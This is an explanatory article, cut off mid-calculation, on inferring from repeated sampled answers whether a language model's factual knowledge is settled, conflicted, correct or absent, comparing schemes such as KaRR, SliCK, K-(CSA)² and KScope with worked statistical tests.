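# Inferring what a language model knows from its answers: statistical tests for stable, correct and conflicted knowledge

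## What can a model's answers tell us about its knowledge?

A language model is a program that continues text. It picks up a good deal of factual information from the very large body of writing its developers train it on, and people draw on that information by asking it questions. Asking a question once doesn't settle whether the model knows the answer, because it can answer the same question differently a minute later, and a small change of wording can also change the answer.

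Some researchers therefore collect many answers to the same question and use statistical tests to decide whether the model has one settled answer, several competing ones or none. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full procedure of this kind. It samples a hundred answers to a question and assigns the model's knowledge one of five statuses, based on how consistent the answers are and whether they are correct.

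### From a prompt to an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. A decoder picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then runs the computation again on the longer text, and these steps repeat until the answer is complete.

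The decoder usually samples, meaning that it draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the draw as a lookup in which the decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and picks the token whose segment contains that number. Another run may generate a different number and so pick a different token. Because the model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens already chosen, one early difference can lead to a different answer even though the model has not changed.

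Temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw. For four candidate tokens with fixed scores, Hydari and Iqbal work out probabilities that come, in round figures, to these:

| Token's score | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. The limit is greedy decoding, in which the decoder always picks that token. Software usually treats a temperature setting of zero as greedy decoding.

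Greedy decoding removes the randomness from a model's answers, but it also hides most of what a tester wants to see. If a model gives one name a probability of 40% and another 35%, greedy decoding returns the first name every time, so a hundred repetitions look the same as a hundred from a model that gives that name 99%. It also doesn't reliably find the most probable answer, because it maximises the probability of the next token and not of the whole sequence, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a model would begin its answer with "Marie" 40% of the time, "Wilhelm" 30% and "Röntgen" 30%. Greedy decoding would begin with "Marie", although 60% of sampled answers would name Wilhelm Röntgen.

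Even greedy decoding does not always give the same output for the same prompt. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digit, and fast software chooses that order according to how many requests it is processing together. When two tokens nearly tie, the last digit can determine which is chosen. In a demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-8B, answered one fixed prompt greedily, alone and in four kinds of batch. The output from a batch of eight differed from the output of the run alone starting at the 58th token, while the outputs from the other three batches matched it. Because the demonstration used only one prompt, it does not show how often this happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*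 (2025) found that computing in 32-bit precision makes outputs much more repeatable. These accidental differences cannot replace sampling, because they have no consistent relation to the model's probabilities.

How much a model's sampled answers vary depends partly on the temperature. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each question of a four-option general-knowledge test ten times and counted the questions on which at least nine of the ten answers agreed. For Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small model, the share was 79% at temperature 0.3 and 50% at temperature 1. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it was 98% and 94%. As the temperature rose, the small model's average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%, but the share of questions on which it gave a stable wrong answer fell from 22% to 7%. The low temperature had made the model look settled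 on many wrong answers that it gave only some of the time at temperature 1. Xiao and colleagues sample at temperature 1 to leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

### One question, asked once

In the slides that accompany KScope, Xiao and colleagues use the question "Who received the first Nobel Prize in physics?" Its support set, the list of answers that count as possible, contains Wilhelm Röntgen, Marie Curie and Albert Einstein. One sampled response names Röntgen, who won in 1901 for discovering X-rays. Another states that Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and a third that Einstein won the physics prize for 1921. The statements about Curie and Einstein are true, but they don't answer the question.

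These responses come from the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can draw on from training alone (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). When the prompt also includes a short passage stating that Röntgen received the first prize, all the responses on the slide name Röntgen. Contextual knowledge is what a model answers when the prompt includes a supporting text. The two can differ, as they do here, and a correct answer to a prompt that contains the answer is not evidence that the model would have produced it unaided.

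Suppose a tester asks the question once, without the passage, and gets "Röntgen". That might be luck, since a model with no preference among the three names would give the right one a third of the time. If the answer were "Curie", it might be a slip, because a model that names Röntgen nine times in ten still names someone else one time in ten. The wording might also have led to "Curie", since "first" and "Nobel Prize" probably occur together often in sentences about her. A question about the 1901 physics prize might produce her name less often.

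A single answer is weak evidence of whether a model is settled or divided. A settled model might name Röntgen 90% of the time, while a divided one names Röntgen 45% of the time and Curie another 45%. One answer of "Röntgen" is then only twice as probable from the settled model as from the divided one. Ten in a row are 1,024 times as probable from the settled model, provided that the answers are independent draws.

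We also can't infer much from the fact that a model gives an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the true date is in autumn). Any one of these answers, read alone, looks like a remembered fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers optimise them for tests, most of which award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know".

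### Asking in more than one way

Repeating a question in the same words does not show how the answer depends on the wording. An early paper on wording, *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks in text. The usual test of BERT's factual knowledge, the LAMA benchmark, used one handwritten prompt for each kind of fact, and the smaller version of BERT completed 31.1% of them correctly. Jiang and colleagues argued that a model may have seen a fact phrased quite differently during training, so failure on one prompt does not show that the model lacks the fact. Accuracy with a fixed prompt is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can recall.

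"How Can We Know What Language Models Know?" tests alternative prompts to tighten the lower bound on what a model knows. Some prompts came from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, and others from machine-translating a prompt into another language and back. Choosing the best single prompt for each kind of fact raised accuracy to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of prompts reached 39.6%. Even replacing "in" with "at" in a prompt about the position a sportsperson plays raised accuracy by 23.2 percentage points.

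In one of their examples, rewording a prompt changed BERT's top answer from wrong to right, though the probability of the right answer barely changed. Given "DirectX is developed by", BERT put Intel at about 35% and Microsoft, the correct answer, at about 11% (converted from the printed log probabilities). Given "DirectX is created by", it put Microsoft at about 11% again and Intel at 10%. A tester who saw only the top answer would conclude that BERT knew the fact under one wording and not the other, when most of the difference was in how strongly the wording favoured a wrong answer.

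The lower bound holds only if correct answers are not guesses. If a fact counts as known whenever any of the collected prompts elicits it, the figure for the same BERT model rises as high as 52.6%, but trying more prompts also gives the model more chances to guess correctly. Xiao and colleagues instead spread their hundred responses over twenty paraphrases of the question and pool the results, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single wording.

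### From the answers to the answer distribution

The collected answers, the answer distribution and the stored information are easy to confuse. The collected answers are a list, for example Röntgen 58 times, Curie 30 times and Einstein 12 times. The answer distribution is the probability of each possible answer under stated prompts and sampling settings. The stored information is whatever the model retained from training that produces this distribution.

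A model's answer distribution can't be read directly from its token probabilities, even when its internals are open, because many different texts can lead to the same answer and the answer's probability is the sum over all of them. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible texts of just twenty tokens, and in KScope the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which takes far more than twenty tokens. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat the true distribution as unobservable and estimate it from how often each answer appears.

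A coin can illustrate the statistical terms used to draw conclusions from counts. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, flips it ten times and gets nine heads. The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, in this case that the coin is fair. The number of heads in n flips follows the binomial distribution: the probability of exactly k heads is n!/(k!(n−k)!) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k), where p is the chance of heads on one flip. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a fair coin, 11 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten flips contain nine or ten heads, so the p-value is 0.011. The significance level is a threshold that the tester sets beforehand, which is 0.05 in KScope. Since 0.011 is below 0.05, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

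Eight heads would have given a p-value of 0.055, so the test would not have rejected the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The coin could still be biased, because this result would mean only that ten flips were not enough to rule out a fair coin. The p-value is also not the probability that the coin is fair. With a threshold of 0.05, a tester who examines many fair coins will wrongly reject, on average, at most one in twenty of them.

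When a question has three possible answers, the counts follow a multinomial distribution. If a model picks each answer independently and with equal probability, the probability of the counts a, b and c in n answers is n!/(a!b!c!) × (1/3)^n. An exact test adds up the probabilities of all results no more probable than the one observed. For example, if a model answers Röntgen five times, Curie once and Einstein never, the p-value is 39/729, or 0.053, which is just too high to rule out random picking among the three names. If all six answers are Röntgen, the p-value is 0.004, which is low enough to rule it out.

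### From the answer distribution to stored information

Statistical tests on a model's answers can establish a lot about how those answers are distributed, but a claim about what information the model stores needs further argument. Similarly, rolling a loaded die ten thousand times shows how often each face comes up, but not where the weight is.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defines knowledge as information a model has stored about its training data, regardless of the form in which that information appeared. Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (behavior on a given occasion). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the question's wording.

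Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, produced the same kind of failure under controlled conditions. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about half of these people, and tested them on the other half. When the biographies came in a single wording and a fixed order, a model could recite them but scored close to zero on questions such as where a person was born. The model had stored the information, but in a form it could not use to answer them. Rewording the biographies or shuffling their sentences before training raised the scores sharply.

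Something similar seems to hold in far larger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models a Wikipedia passage cut off just before a name or date. They counted a fact as encoded if most attempts to supply the missing item, or to answer a question in the same context, were correct. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 25–33% of them when asked plain questions, in two phrasings and in both directions, and answering without intermediate steps. "Encoded" is still a judgement based on answers, and a rich passage may help a model infer a name as well as recall it, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable items. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes more extreme cases, in which models rank a correct answer above every wrong candidate but fail to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

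The opposite mistake is to infer that a model knows something because it answers correctly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a finding that BERT relied partly on how many words two sentences shared when judging whether one followed from the other. This shortcut often gives the right answer. Shortcuts can also work for factual questions. In the data that Jiang and colleagues used, French is the correct answer to more than half of the questions about a person's native language. A model that always answered "French" would be perfectly consistent and usually right, without having stored anything about the people.

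## Which states of knowledge do researchers distinguish?

A measure of knowledge has to distinguish a remembered fact from a common guess, such as "French" for a person's native language. *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score for this purpose, the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR). Later schemes sort the model's answers into categories. Their labels are similar, but the same set of answers can count as knowledge under one scheme and as a lack of knowledge under another.

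### Comparing an answer with a baseline

KaRR applies to facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Shakespeare, occupation, playwright. It compares the probability of the object when the prompt gives both the subject and the relation with its probability when the prompt gives only one of them:

KaRR_r = P(o | s, r) / P(o | s)

KaRR_s = P(o | s, r) / P(o | r)

KaRR = √(KaRR_r × KaRR_s)

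The letters s, r and o stand for the subject, relation and object, and P(o | s, r) is the probability that the model completes a prompt about s and r with o. P(o | s) is the average probability of o across prompts that keep the subject but change the relation, such as "Shakespeare married a". P(o | r) is the average probability of o across prompts that keep the relation but change the subject, such as "Dante worked as a".

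Suppose a model completes a prompt about an actor's native language with "French" 60% of the time. It gives that answer 50% of the time on average when the prompt is about other people's native languages, and 5% of the time when the prompt mentions the actor but isn't about native language. The two ratios are 60/5 = 12 and 60/50 = 1.2, and KaRR, their geometric mean, is 3.8. If the average for other people were only 1%, KaRR would be 26.8, because the answer would depend more on who the actor is.

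Each of these probabilities covers many wordings. For example, "Swan of Avon" is another name for Shakespeare, and "dramatist" is another word for playwright. Dong and colleagues add up the probabilities of the object's different names after each prompt, then take a weighted sum over the prompts. They read these probabilities from the model instead of sampling answers, so the method requires access to the model's token probabilities.

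A fact counts as known if its KaRR is above 22. Dong and colleagues chose this threshold so that, out of 200 facts, the share counted as known matched the share that human judges thought GPT2-XL, a small older model, knew. They then applied it to twenty models, though a threshold fitted to one model may not suit the others.

Researchers tested whether KaRR resists guessing by replacing the objects of true facts with common but wrong ones. KaRR still counted about 1.9% of these false facts as known to GPT2-XL. The figure was 3.8% for a method that checks only the model's top answer to a single prompt, and 64% for one that accepts any of the top ten answers. A plain average of the object's probability over several prompts accepted none of the false facts, but its rank correlation with human ratings of what the model knew was 0.32, compared with 0.43 for KaRR.

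Because KaRR is a ratio, a fact can pass the threshold even when the model rarely gives the right answer. If the object's probability is 2% with the full prompt and 0.05% in both baselines, KaRR is 40 and the fact counts as known, although the model would give a different answer 98% of the time. KaRR therefore measures whether the model connects the object with this subject and relation, not whether a user who asks would get the right answer.

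### Counting correct answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to find out which facts in a set of training examples were new to a model. Their model, PaLM 2-S, had not been trained to follow instructions, so they used a four-shot prompt, which starts with four solved questions of the same kind to show the model the format.

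The choice of solved questions affects the answer, so Gekhman and colleagues used ten random four-shot prompts for every question. With each prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. The category depends only on which of them are correct:

| Category | Ten greedy answers | 160 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result |
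| MaybeKnown | Some correct, some wrong | Any result |
| WeaklyKnown | All wrong | At least one correct |
| Unknown | All wrong | All wrong |

For example, the greedy answers to "What is the capital of Toledo District?" included both Belmopan and the correct answer, Punta Gorda, so the fact is MaybeKnown. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model never gave "journalist" as a greedy answer but gave it in some samples, so that fact is WeaklyKnown. Across the dataset, 24% of the facts were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown.

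Gekhman and colleagues count a fact as known after even one correct answer because they think the model must then have some association with it. This is plausible when a question has thousands of possible answers, but much less so when it has only a few. In their training data, 71% of the questions about which country something was created in were HighlyKnown, compared with 3% of the questions about where a person was educated. The model may know more about countries, but countries are also easier to guess, and SliCK has no baseline like KaRR's to separate the two explanations. On a three-option question, a model that picks at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 160 samples, and SliCK would then classify the fact as known.

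The Unknown category has the opposite weakness, since it requires that no sampled answer be correct. If the samples are independent, a model that gives the right answer 1% of the time has a 20% chance of never giving it in 160 samples. The chance is higher if only some of the ten prompts elicit the answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that the Unknown label became less reliable when they used fewer than ten prompts.

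SliCK also marks some correct answers as wrong, because it accepts only answers that exactly match the reference text. Gekhman and colleagues inspected 100 answers that did not match and judged 90 to be wrong. Of the other ten, six were paraphrases of the correct answer and four were more or less specific than the reference. These errors all make SliCK more likely to place a fact in too low a category.

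### Separating settled errors from guesses

Unknown covers both a model that gives the same wrong answer 170 times and a model that gives a different wrong answer each time. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, split these cases apart. Their scheme, K-(CSA)², uses seven answers to the same prompt, one greedy and six sampled, and has six categories:

| Category | Rule |
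|---|---|
| Highly Known | All answers correct |
| Maybe Known | Greedy answer correct, but not all sampled answers |
| Weakly Known | Greedy answer wrong, at least one sampled answer correct |
| Unconfident Unknown | No answer correct, and all sampled answers differ |
| May Confident Unknown | No answer correct, and some but not all sampled answers agree |
| Confident Unknown | No answer correct, and all sampled answers agree |

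In this scheme, confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer, or max_i(f_i / n), where f_i is the number of times answer i appears among n samples. Fang and Tang compute it only when no answer is correct, but two of their examples break this rule. For the question of which planet is the largest, they label the answers "Mars", "Venus", "Jupiter", "Saturn" and "Neptune" as Unconfident Unknown, and another list that contains "Jupiter" as May Confident Unknown. Jupiter is the correct answer, so both lists should count as known. This looks like a mistake in the examples, since they state the rule in several places.

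The three known categories in K-(CSA)² follow different rules from those in SliCK, although Fang and Tang write that they took the definitions from SliCK. A fact is HighlyKnown in SliCK if the greedy answer is right under ten different prompts, however much the sampled answers vary. K-(CSA)² uses only one prompt and also requires the sampled answers to be right.

The extra categories reveal a pattern that accuracy alone would miss. On 3,000 questions, Fang and Tang found that more accurate models less often gave varied wrong answers, while their share of Confident Unknown tended to rise. The stronger models were more settled on their answers in general, including the wrong ones.

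Six samples are not many for telling these categories apart. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and other wrong answers the rest of the time. The probability that all six samples agree is 0.9^6, or 53%, so the label would be Confident Unknown about half the time and May Confident Unknown the other half. May Confident Unknown is also very broad, covering everything from two matching answers out of six to five out of six. Fang and Tang acknowledge that the number of samples and the temperature could change the results.

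In *Know More, Know Clearer*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) use just three categories (mastered, confused and missing) to decide what kind of additional training material a model needs for each question. They sample 16 answers and record how many are correct, along with an uncertainty score that rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens it produces. They then give the model the question, the correct answer, the samples and these figures, and ask it to choose a category.

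The prompt suggests "mastered" for an accuracy of at least 80%, "missing" for at most 20%, and "confused" for anything in between. It allows a tolerance of ten percentage points at both cut-offs and instructs the model to decide based on the pattern of answers. Two questions with the same number of correct answers can therefore fall into different categories.

The evidence for the uncertainty score is that accuracy falls as the score rises. Chen and colleagues sampled 50,000 questions, grouped them into 100 bands of uncertainty and found that average accuracy fell roughly exponentially, with similar curves for models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. But band averages can hide large differences between questions. When they plotted individual questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the three categories overlapped heavily, so for this model the score is weak evidence about any one question.

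The three categories don't clearly cover a wrong answer that a model gives consistently. The prompt describes missing knowledge as scattered guesses or highly uncertain responses. But Chen and colleagues' examples of missing knowledge include the release date of Linkin Park's album *One More Light*, 19 May 2017. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions of it with further training all answered 17 June 2016, which Chen and colleagues call a typical overconfidence error. If a model gave that date in every sample, K-(CSA)² would classify the release date as Confident Unknown for that model.

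A cut-off on accuracy also doesn't account for sampling error. With 16 samples, a model needs 13 correct answers to reach 80%. If its true accuracy is 70%, it will get 13 or more right about a quarter of the time, assuming independent samples. The tolerance of ten points softens the boundary but doesn't measure the probability of a wrong label.

### The five statuses in KScope

Xiao and colleagues define their categories by which answers have the highest probability. Let y_1, ..., y_d be the d answers in the support set and p_i the probability that the model gives answer y_i. The mode set contains the answers tied for the highest probability. Any two answers in it have the same probability, and each of them is more probable than any answer outside it. If m is the number of answers in the mode set, the five statuses are:

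| Knowledge status | Size of the mode set | Is the correct answer in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | m = 1 | Yes |
| Conflicting correct | 1 < m < d | Yes |
| Absent | m = d | Yes, along with every other answer |
| Conflicting wrong | 1 < m < d | No |
| Consistent wrong | m = 1 | No |

A model asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics has consistent correct knowledge if it answers Röntgen, the correct name, more often than Curie or Einstein. If it gives Röntgen and Curie equally often and Einstein less often, its knowledge is conflicting correct. If it gives Curie and Einstein equally often and Röntgen less often, its knowledge is conflicting wrong. If it gives all three names equally often, its knowledge is absent. The same definitions apply to contextual knowledge.

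"Consistent" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the mode set contains only the first answer, so the knowledge is consistent even though the model gives one of the other two 60% of the time.

A response is invalid if the model refuses to answer or names someone who is not in the support set. Xiao and colleagues assign the absent status if significantly more than half of the responses are invalid. Otherwise, they exclude the invalid responses and estimate each answer's probability as its share of the valid ones. If a model refuses 40 times out of 100 and answers "Röntgen" the other 60 times, the estimated probability of Röntgen is therefore 1, and the model's status does not reflect the refusals.

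The status also depends on how many answers are in the support set. Knowledge counts as conflicting only if the mode set contains more than one answer but not the whole support set. A yes/no question has only two answers, so a model that is evenly split between them counts as having absent knowledge. This can also happen with free-form questions, where the support set consists of groups of answers that the model gave. If it names Curie 50 times and Einstein 50 times, every answer in the support set is tied and knowledge is absent. If the tester had offered Röntgen as a third option and the model had never picked him, the same 100 answers would count as conflicting wrong. Xiao and colleagues designed KScope to cover free-form questions and longer lists of options, but tested it only on questions with three options.

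### Why entropy cannot replace the mode set

Entropy is a common measure of how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally probable. For three answers, the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Computing this one number would be simpler than working out which answers are tied, and some earlier work on conflicts between a model's memory and a supporting text used measures based on entropy.

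Xiao and colleagues object that different kinds of distribution can have almost the same entropy. For example, a distribution with two answers tied for the lead, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, has an entropy of about 1.37 bits. So does a distribution with a single leading answer, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20.

No entropy threshold separates all conflicting distributions from all consistent ones, however precisely entropy is measured. For example, the conflicting distribution 0.50, 0.50 and 0 has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls between those of two consistent distributions: 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 (0.16 bits) and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 (1.37 bits). Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it stays the same if "Röntgen" and "Curie" swap probabilities.

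The mode set loses information too. The distributions 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 each have a single most probable answer. If that answer is correct, both are consistent correct, even though their entropies are 0.16 and 1.58 bits. The entropy, or simply the highest probability, is a better guide than the status to how often a model will repeat its most probable answer.

### Two sets of answers under each scheme

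The two distributions with 1.37 bits of entropy also show how the schemes differ. Suppose one model answers the Nobel question with Röntgen 60% of the time and with Curie and Einstein 20% each (set A), and another answers with Röntgen 10% of the time and with Curie and Einstein 45% each (set B). Suppose also that these percentages are the true probabilities, and that the greedy answer is always Röntgen for set A and never Röntgen for set B.

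| Scheme | Set A: Röntgen 60%, Curie 20%, Einstein 20% | Set B: Röntgen 10%, Curie 45%, Einstein 45% |
|---|---|---|
| SliCK | HighlyKnown | WeaklyKnown |
| K-(CSA)² | Usually Maybe Known | Weakly Known or May Confident Unknown |
| Accuracy guidelines of Chen and colleagues | Confused | Missing |
| KScope | Consistent correct | Conflicting wrong |

KaRR is not in the table because these percentages are not enough to compute it. Computing it also requires the probability of "Röntgen" in prompts about other prizes and other relations.

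Set A gets the top label in SliCK because its greedy answers are all correct, even though 40% of the sampled answers are wrong. K-(CSA)² does count the sampled answers, and six of them would all be correct less than 5% of the time. Their 60% accuracy is well below the 80% that the guidelines suggest for mastery. In KScope, the category depends only on which answer is most common, so the model's knowledge is classified as consistent correct.

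For set B, the schemes disagree about whether the model knows the answer. One correct sample is enough for the answer to count as known in SliCK, while an accuracy of 10% suggests that the knowledge is missing. In K-(CSA)², the label depends on which six samples are drawn. At least one of them will be "Röntgen" 47% of the time, which makes the fact Weakly Known. Otherwise, the samples contain only "Curie" and "Einstein", and the label is nearly always May Confident Unknown.

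Now suppose that the second model answers "Curie" 90% of the time and "Röntgen" still 10%. Its accuracy has not changed, so it remains WeaklyKnown in SliCK and "missing" under the accuracy guidelines. In KScope, the label changes from conflicting wrong to consistent wrong. In K-(CSA)², the change affects the label only when none of the six samples is "Röntgen", because all six are then "Curie" and the label is Confident Unknown. SliCK and the accuracy guidelines treat all wrong answers alike, so they can't distinguish a model that splits its errors between two answers from one that always makes the same error.

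Conversely, if Röntgen, the correct answer, falls from 10% to 0% and Curie and Einstein rise to 50% each, SliCK's label changes from WeaklyKnown to Unknown, while KScope's status stays conflicting wrong. KScope's status doesn't depend on how often a correct answer outside the mode set appears. SliCK is more informative here for someone who wants to know whether the model has any trace of the fact.

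KScope's definitions also rely on exact ties, which are rare both in a model's true probabilities and in samples. In a hundred answers from the second model, Curie might appear 48 times and Einstein 41 times, even though the two names are equally probable. Looking only at the most common answer would misclassify this conflict as a stable wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a sequence of hypothesis tests to decide which differences between the counts are large enough to matter.

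## How does a sequence of tests assign a status?

KScope runs up to four tests in a fixed order to decide whether a lead such as Curie's 48 answers to Einstein's 41 is large enough to matter. Each test either settles the status or leads to the next test. KScope uses the correct answer only after the tests, when it checks whether that answer is among those that remain.

### Collecting the answers

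For each question, Xiao and colleagues generate 20 paraphrases and collect 100 responses at temperature 1, an average of five per paraphrase. The prompt lists three numbered options and tells the model to answer without relying on any outside text, explain its reasoning briefly step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), and then select the most appropriate option. To measure contextual knowledge, they collect another 100 responses with a supporting passage in the prompt and run the same tests on those.

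The prompt does not mention "I don't know" as a possible response, so a model can refuse only by departing from its instructions. Few refusals are therefore weak evidence that the model knows anything about the question.

Two of the four datasets come with three fixed options. Hemonc contains comparisons of cancer treatments, with the options superior, inferior and no different, and PubMedQA contains medical research questions, with the options yes, no and maybe. The other two are NQ, a set of Google search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For these, Xiao and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, write two wrong options to go with each correct answer.

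The instructions for GPT-4o include three solved examples. In one, the question is which continent is the largest, and the wrong options are Africa and Europe. In another, the question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the wrong options are "No" and "Maybe". Adding "Maybe" could change the status, because an even split between "Yes" and "No" counts as absent knowledge when those are the only options, but as conflicting knowledge when there is a third.

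Xiao and colleagues chose 100 responses and 20 paraphrases per question after a trial with one model, Llama-8B, on one dataset, Hemonc. As they added responses and paraphrases, the share of questions whose status changed levelled off at about these values. This suggests that the statuses had become fairly stable for that model and dataset, though a stable status can still be wrong. Testing nine models on all 16,927 questions in the four datasets, with and without a supporting passage, takes about 30 million responses.

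### The order of the tests

Each test has a significance level of 0.05. For a question with three options, the sequence is:

| Step | Test | Null hypothesis | If significant | If not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-sided exact binomial | Valid and invalid responses are equally probable | Absent | Go to step 2 |
| 2 | Exact multinomial | All three options are equally probable | Go to step 3 | Absent |
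| 3 | Likelihood ratio | All three options are equally probable | Keep two options and go to step 4 | Absent |
| 4 | One-sided exact binomial | The two remaining options are equally probable | Consistent | Conflicting |

Suppose we ask a model 100 times who received the first Nobel Prize in physics. It answers "Röntgen" 46 times, "Curie" 38 times and "Einstein" 12 times, and refuses 4 times. The calculations below treat the responses as independent, although responses to the same paraphrase of the question may resemble each other.

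### Step 1: are most responses invalid?

The null hypothesis is that a response is as likely to be invalid as valid, and the alternative is that invalid responses are more probable. If v of the 100 responses are invalid, the p-value is the probability of getting at least v heads from 100 flips of a fair coin:

p = Σ C(100, k) / 2^100, summed over k from v to 100

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of 100. With 4 invalid responses, the p-value is practically 1, so KScope sets the refusals aside and moves on to step 2 with the 96 valid answers.

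A question stops at step 1 only if at least 59 of the 100 responses are invalid. With 59 the p-value is 0.044, while with 58 it is 0.067, which is not significant. A model that refuses 58 times and answers "Röntgen" the other 42 times therefore passes step 1, and the later steps classify its knowledge as consistent correct. If it refused 59 times and answered "Röntgen" 41 times, step 1 would classify its knowledge as absent.

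A model's valid answers don't all have to agree for it to get the label "consistent correct". A model that gives 58 invalid responses and answers "Röntgen" 30 times, "Curie" 8 times and "Einstein" 4 times still gets this label, although fewer than a third of its responses name Röntgen. Anyone predicting what a user will see should therefore check the number of invalid responses as well as the status.

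### Step 2: is the model guessing uniformly?

Next, KScope tests whether the model could be picking among the three options with equal probability. The null hypothesis is p_1 = p_2 = p_3 = 1/3, and the alternative is that at least one of these probabilities differs from 1/3. The exact test works as it did for the six answers in the earlier example, but with more possible results. There are 4,753 ways to divide 96 answers among three options, and a computer can easily go through them all.

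An approximation by hand uses the chi-square statistic, which compares each observed count O with the count E expected under the null hypothesis:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Uniform guessing would produce 32 answers for each name on average, so

χ² = (14² + 6² + 20²) / 32 = 632 / 32 = 19.75

With three options, a value above 5.99 is significant at the 0.05 level. A value of 19.75 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00005, and the exact p-value is also far below 0.05. The model is not guessing uniformly, so the question goes on to step 3.

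With counts of 40, 30 and 26, the chi-square statistic would be only 3.25 and the p-value about 0.20. The test would not rule out uniform guessing, so KScope would label the knowledge absent even though Röntgen was ten answers ahead. Questions that stopped at step 1 also get this label. In their slides, Xiao and colleagues count three behaviours as absent knowledge: refusing to respond, giving an invalid answer and picking valid answers at random. Recording the step at which each question stopped would help to separate them.

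### Step 3: which two answers remain?

Step 3 again uses uniform guessing as the null hypothesis, but now with three specific alternatives. In each of them, two options are tied and the remaining one is less probable. Xiao and colleagues estimate the probability of each tied option as the average share of the pair. With n_1 = 46, n_2 = 38, n_3 = 12 and a total of n = 96, the alternatives are:

| Tied options | Estimated probability of each | Estimated probability of the remaining option | Is the remaining option less probable? |
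|---|---|---|---|
| Röntgen and Curie | 42/96 = 0.44 | Einstein, 12/96 = 0.13 | Yes |
| Röntgen and Einstein | 29/96 = 0.30 | Curie, 38/96 = 0.40 | No |
| Curie and Einstein | 25/96 = 0.26 | Röntgen, 46/96 = 0.48 | No |

KScope rejects an alternative immediately if the estimates contradict it, so only the tie between Röntgen and Curie is left. A likelihood ratio test then compares this alternative with uniform guessing. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed counts if that hypothesis is true. The test statistic is twice the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods, which for this alternative works out to

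G = 2 [(n_1 + n_2) ln(3(n_1 + n_2) / 2n) + n_3 ln(3n_3 / n)]

With the counts from the example,

G = 2 [84 ln(1.3125) + 12 ln(0.375)] = 2 (22.84 − 11.77) = 22.1

A G of 22.1 means that the observed counts are about 64,000 times as probable under the alternative as under uniform guessing.

Converting G into a p-value requires the number of degrees of freedom, which is how many more quantities the alternative hypothesis estimates from the data than the null hypothesis does. Xiao and colleagues don't state this number, but the usual rule gives 1, because uniform guessing fixes all the probabilities in advance, while the alternative estimates one quantity, the share of the remaining option. The p-value is then about 0.000003.

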